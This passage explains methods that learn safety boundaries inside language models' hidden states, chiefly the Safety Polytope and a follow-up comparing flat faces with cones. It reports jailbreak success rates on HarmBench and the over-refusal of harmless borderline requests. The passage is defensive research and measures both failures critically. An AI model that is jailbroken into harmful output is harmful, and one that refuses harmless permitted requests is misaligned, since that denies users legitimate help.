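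The weights also depend on what demonstrators do, which is not the same as what people object to, so the method is most likely to miss the limits that everybody keeps. For example, the time spent driving on the pavement is zero in every acceptable demonstration. The method gives that feature no weight, and the learner permits driving on the pavement.

A designer should therefore combine only features that people will trade off against each other. The collector can check this by showing people several behaviours with the same combined value but different mixtures of the original features. If people accept some and reject others, they have a limit that the combined feature can't represent.

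### The Safety Polytope

Language models have far more features than any of these examples. At each layer, a model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a *hidden state*. In Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the list has 4,096 numbers. Halving the error of a convex hull with that many features would require multiplying the number of interior demonstrations by a 617-digit number. Free disposal does not help, because there is no reason a larger value of any one of the numbers in a hidden state should be safer.

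Random projection, a standard way to shorten such lists, would not shorten this one. Keeping the distances between a million points accurate to within 10% takes about 12,000 dimensions, according to a bound that Balestriero and colleagues quote.

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, started from CoCoRL, which permits the convex hull of demonstrated policies. They kept the idea of a safe region with flat faces but changed how the learner finds it. Their method, the Safety Polytope, works as follows:

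1. **Record hidden states.** The researchers run labelled safe and unsafe text through the model and save the hidden states from one layer.
2. **Encode them.** A small added network, the concept encoder, turns each hidden state into a list f of 16,384 numbers. A penalty keeps most of these close to zero, so that each one is more likely to stand for a single idea.
3. **Fit the faces.** Each face k has a list of weights φ_k and a threshold ξ_k, and gives a text the score s_k = φ_k·f − ξ_k. The text counts as safe if no score is above zero.
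4. **Steer.** While the model writes, the method checks its hidden state before each new token. If the state is outside the polytope, the method looks for a nearby state inside it and lets the model continue from there.

The learner finds the weights and thresholds by minimising a penalty. With a margin m, a safe text adds max(0, m + s_k) to the penalty for every face, and an unsafe text adds max(0, m − s_k) for the one face assigned to it. If the margin is 1, a safe text with a score of −5 on a face adds nothing for that face, and one with a score of −0.4 adds 0.6. An unsafe text with a score of 3 on its assigned face adds nothing, and one with a score of 0.2 adds 0.8.

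The unsafe texts are essential. If every example were safe, the learner could bring this penalty to zero by setting all the weights to zero and every threshold to m, and it would then permit everything. The hull, by contrast, forbids whatever nobody has demonstrated. The Safety Polytope therefore has no guarantee against over-permitting, but it can learn from a feasible number of examples. Thirty faces, each with 16,384 weights and a threshold, have about 490,000 unknown numbers in total, which is a lot, but the total grows linearly with the number of features, not exponentially.

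Chen and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a standard collection of attempts to make models produce harmful answers. For each model, they trained on 80% of the examples from the three kinds of attempt that worked best, then tested on nine kinds. They also checked whether the model could still answer the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU.

| Model | Harmful attempts that succeeded, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
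|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% → 0.3% | 45.8% → 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% → 3.3% | 63.4% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% → 11.8% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The average for Qwen2 combines very different results. One kind of attempt, which none of the training examples covered, still succeeded every time, while the other eight succeeded only 0.8% of the time on average. The success rate for the same untrained kind fell from 60% to 2% on Llama 2 and from 100% to 14% on Ministral. A learned boundary can thus work well on unfamiliar cases for one model and fail completely for another.

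For Ministral, the concept encoder cut the success rate across seven kinds of attempt from about half to 1.7%. Qwen2, whose hidden states have only 1,536 numbers, did about as well without the encoder as with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that these shorter lists of numbers may be easier to separate directly.

An ordinary neural network with about as many parameters as the polytope was better at telling safe text from unsafe text (92.9% accuracy for Ministral, compared with the polytope's 90.8%). But when the researchers used it for steering, about 41% of attempts still succeeded. Steering requires knowing which way to move a hidden state as well as which side of the boundary it is on, and a flat face of the polytope gives the same direction everywhere.

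The method also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues found that steering could make a model's answers incoherent, particularly Ministral's, when someone was trying to get harmful content. They also labelled every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, including the harmless ones, which can make the learner forbid too much, just as labelling whole runs of driving can.

### Whether the boundary is really flat

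A later study, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (Uehara, Imai and colleagues, 2026), tested how many faces the polytope needs and whether they should be flat. It fitted a separate set of faces for each of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled questions and answers.

They replaced the concept encoder with a *sparse autoencoder*. This network also turns a hidden state into a long list of mostly zeros, but it must rebuild the original state from the list, so it cannot discard much information. They then grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and pointed the first faces towards those clusters.

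On Qwen3.5-9B, two faces were best in 12 of the 14 categories. One category needed three, and the results table has no entry for the other. Accuracy ranged from 94.9% for misinformation to 99.0% for drugs and weapons. On the older Qwen2 1.5B, two faces were best in 10 categories, while starting the faces in random directions required between 5 and 25 of them.

Two flat faces are far easier to learn than thirty, but using fewer faces sometimes made the smaller model less accurate. For child abuse, accuracy was 83.3% with two faces from the autoencoder and 93.1% with five faces that started at random. The study has no results with random starts for Qwen3.5-9B, so part of the improvement there may come from the better model rather than the autoencoder.

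Uehara and colleagues also tried replacing each flat face with a cone around a cluster of unsafe examples and counting everything outside the cones as safe. This safe region is generally not convex, because the straight line between two safe points can pass through a cone, just as the average of two safe paths around a stalled lorry can hit it.

In a test with all the categories together and 36 faces or cones, cones were right 95.6% of the time and flat faces 94.0%. Averaged over the categories, the two kinds of error were:

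| Shape | Safe text wrongly forbidden | Unsafe text wrongly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Flat faces | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Cones | 3.8% | 5.7% |

Cones halved the over-forbidding and permitted slightly more unsafe text. The researchers blame the flat faces' lower accuracy on having scaled only the cones' weights to a common size, so this is weaker evidence against flat faces than it seems. When each category had its own model, flat faces averaged 96.9% and cones 97.0% over the 12 categories with results for both. A flat boundary therefore seems to be a good approximation for this dataset once the features are well chosen.

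The difference in over-forbidding could still matter in practice. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful and the error rates above carry over. Out of 10,000 requests, flat faces would stop about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 780 harmless ones, while cones would stop 94 harmful and 380 harmless ones.

### Harmless requests near the line

For language models, those harmless requests correspond to acceptable behaviour near the frontier. A question about how to kill a frozen program, for example, contains a word that is also common in requests for help with violence.

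Uehara and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 482 requests to Qwen2 1.5B. They compared flat faces with NemoGuard, a separate safety model that reads either the request or the answer.

| Defence | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 96.5% |
| Flat faces | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| NemoGuard on answers | 83.0% | 95.5% |
| NemoGuard on requests | 82.4% | 89.4% |

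The flat faces blocked 1.7 percentage points more of the harmful requests and 7.2 points more of the harmless ones. The test had only 482 requests, so the gain on harmful ones is at most eight requests and could be due to chance. But the flat faces needed far less computing, at 0.18 milliseconds per check compared with about 59 for NemoGuard.

The harm from over-forbidding also depends on what the system does at the boundary. Chen and colleagues tried a version of the Safety Polytope that wrote "Sorry" whenever the hidden state left the polytope. On MMLU, whose questions are harmless, Ministral's score fell from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. With steering, which makes a small correction to the hidden state instead, the same model scored 63.3%. The polytope was wrong about many harmless questions in both cases, but steering usually left the answer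 intact. A designer who expects the learned safe region to be too small should therefore prefer a mild response near its edge.

More examples near the line should also help. Text that is on the right side of every face of the polytope by more than the margin adds nothing to the penalty, so only text near a face, or on the wrong side of one, moves the faces.

Suppose a learner gives each request a danger score from 0 to 10. Ordinary harmless requests score up to 2 and ordinary harmful ones score 8 or more. Any limit between 2 and 8 fits these examples, and adding ordinary requests would not narrow the range. If the learner puts the limit in the middle, at 5, it will wrongly refuse a harmless request that scores 5.5.

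Adding that request to the training data, labelled as harmless, moves the middle of the range to 6.75. The learner now answers it, but would also answer a harmful request that scores 6. Adding that harmful request as well narrows the range to between 5.5 and 6, and the learner gets both right. So adding only harmless borderline requests makes the learner refuse fewer harmless requests but risks making it answer more harmful ones. Adding pairs of similar requests, one harmless and one harmful, avoids this.

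The learner can help find requests near the boundary. People cannot choose a hidden state directly, but the collector can run thousands of unlabelled requests through the model and ask people to label those with scores closest to zero. This is an inference from the yes-or-no methods for driving, and it shares their difficulty that people disagree most about requests near the boundary. However, mistaken labels do less damage here than in a hull, because the penalty weighs each example against all the others.

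Borderline requests also need a separate test. If they make up 2% of an ordinary test set, a model that gets every one of them wrong can still score 98%. A model can therefore have high average accuracy on BeaverTails and still judge borderline requests poorly. A useful test would consist mainly of matched borderline pairs, one request harmless and the other harmful. It would report refusals separately for each half, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the harmful half and zero on the harmless half.
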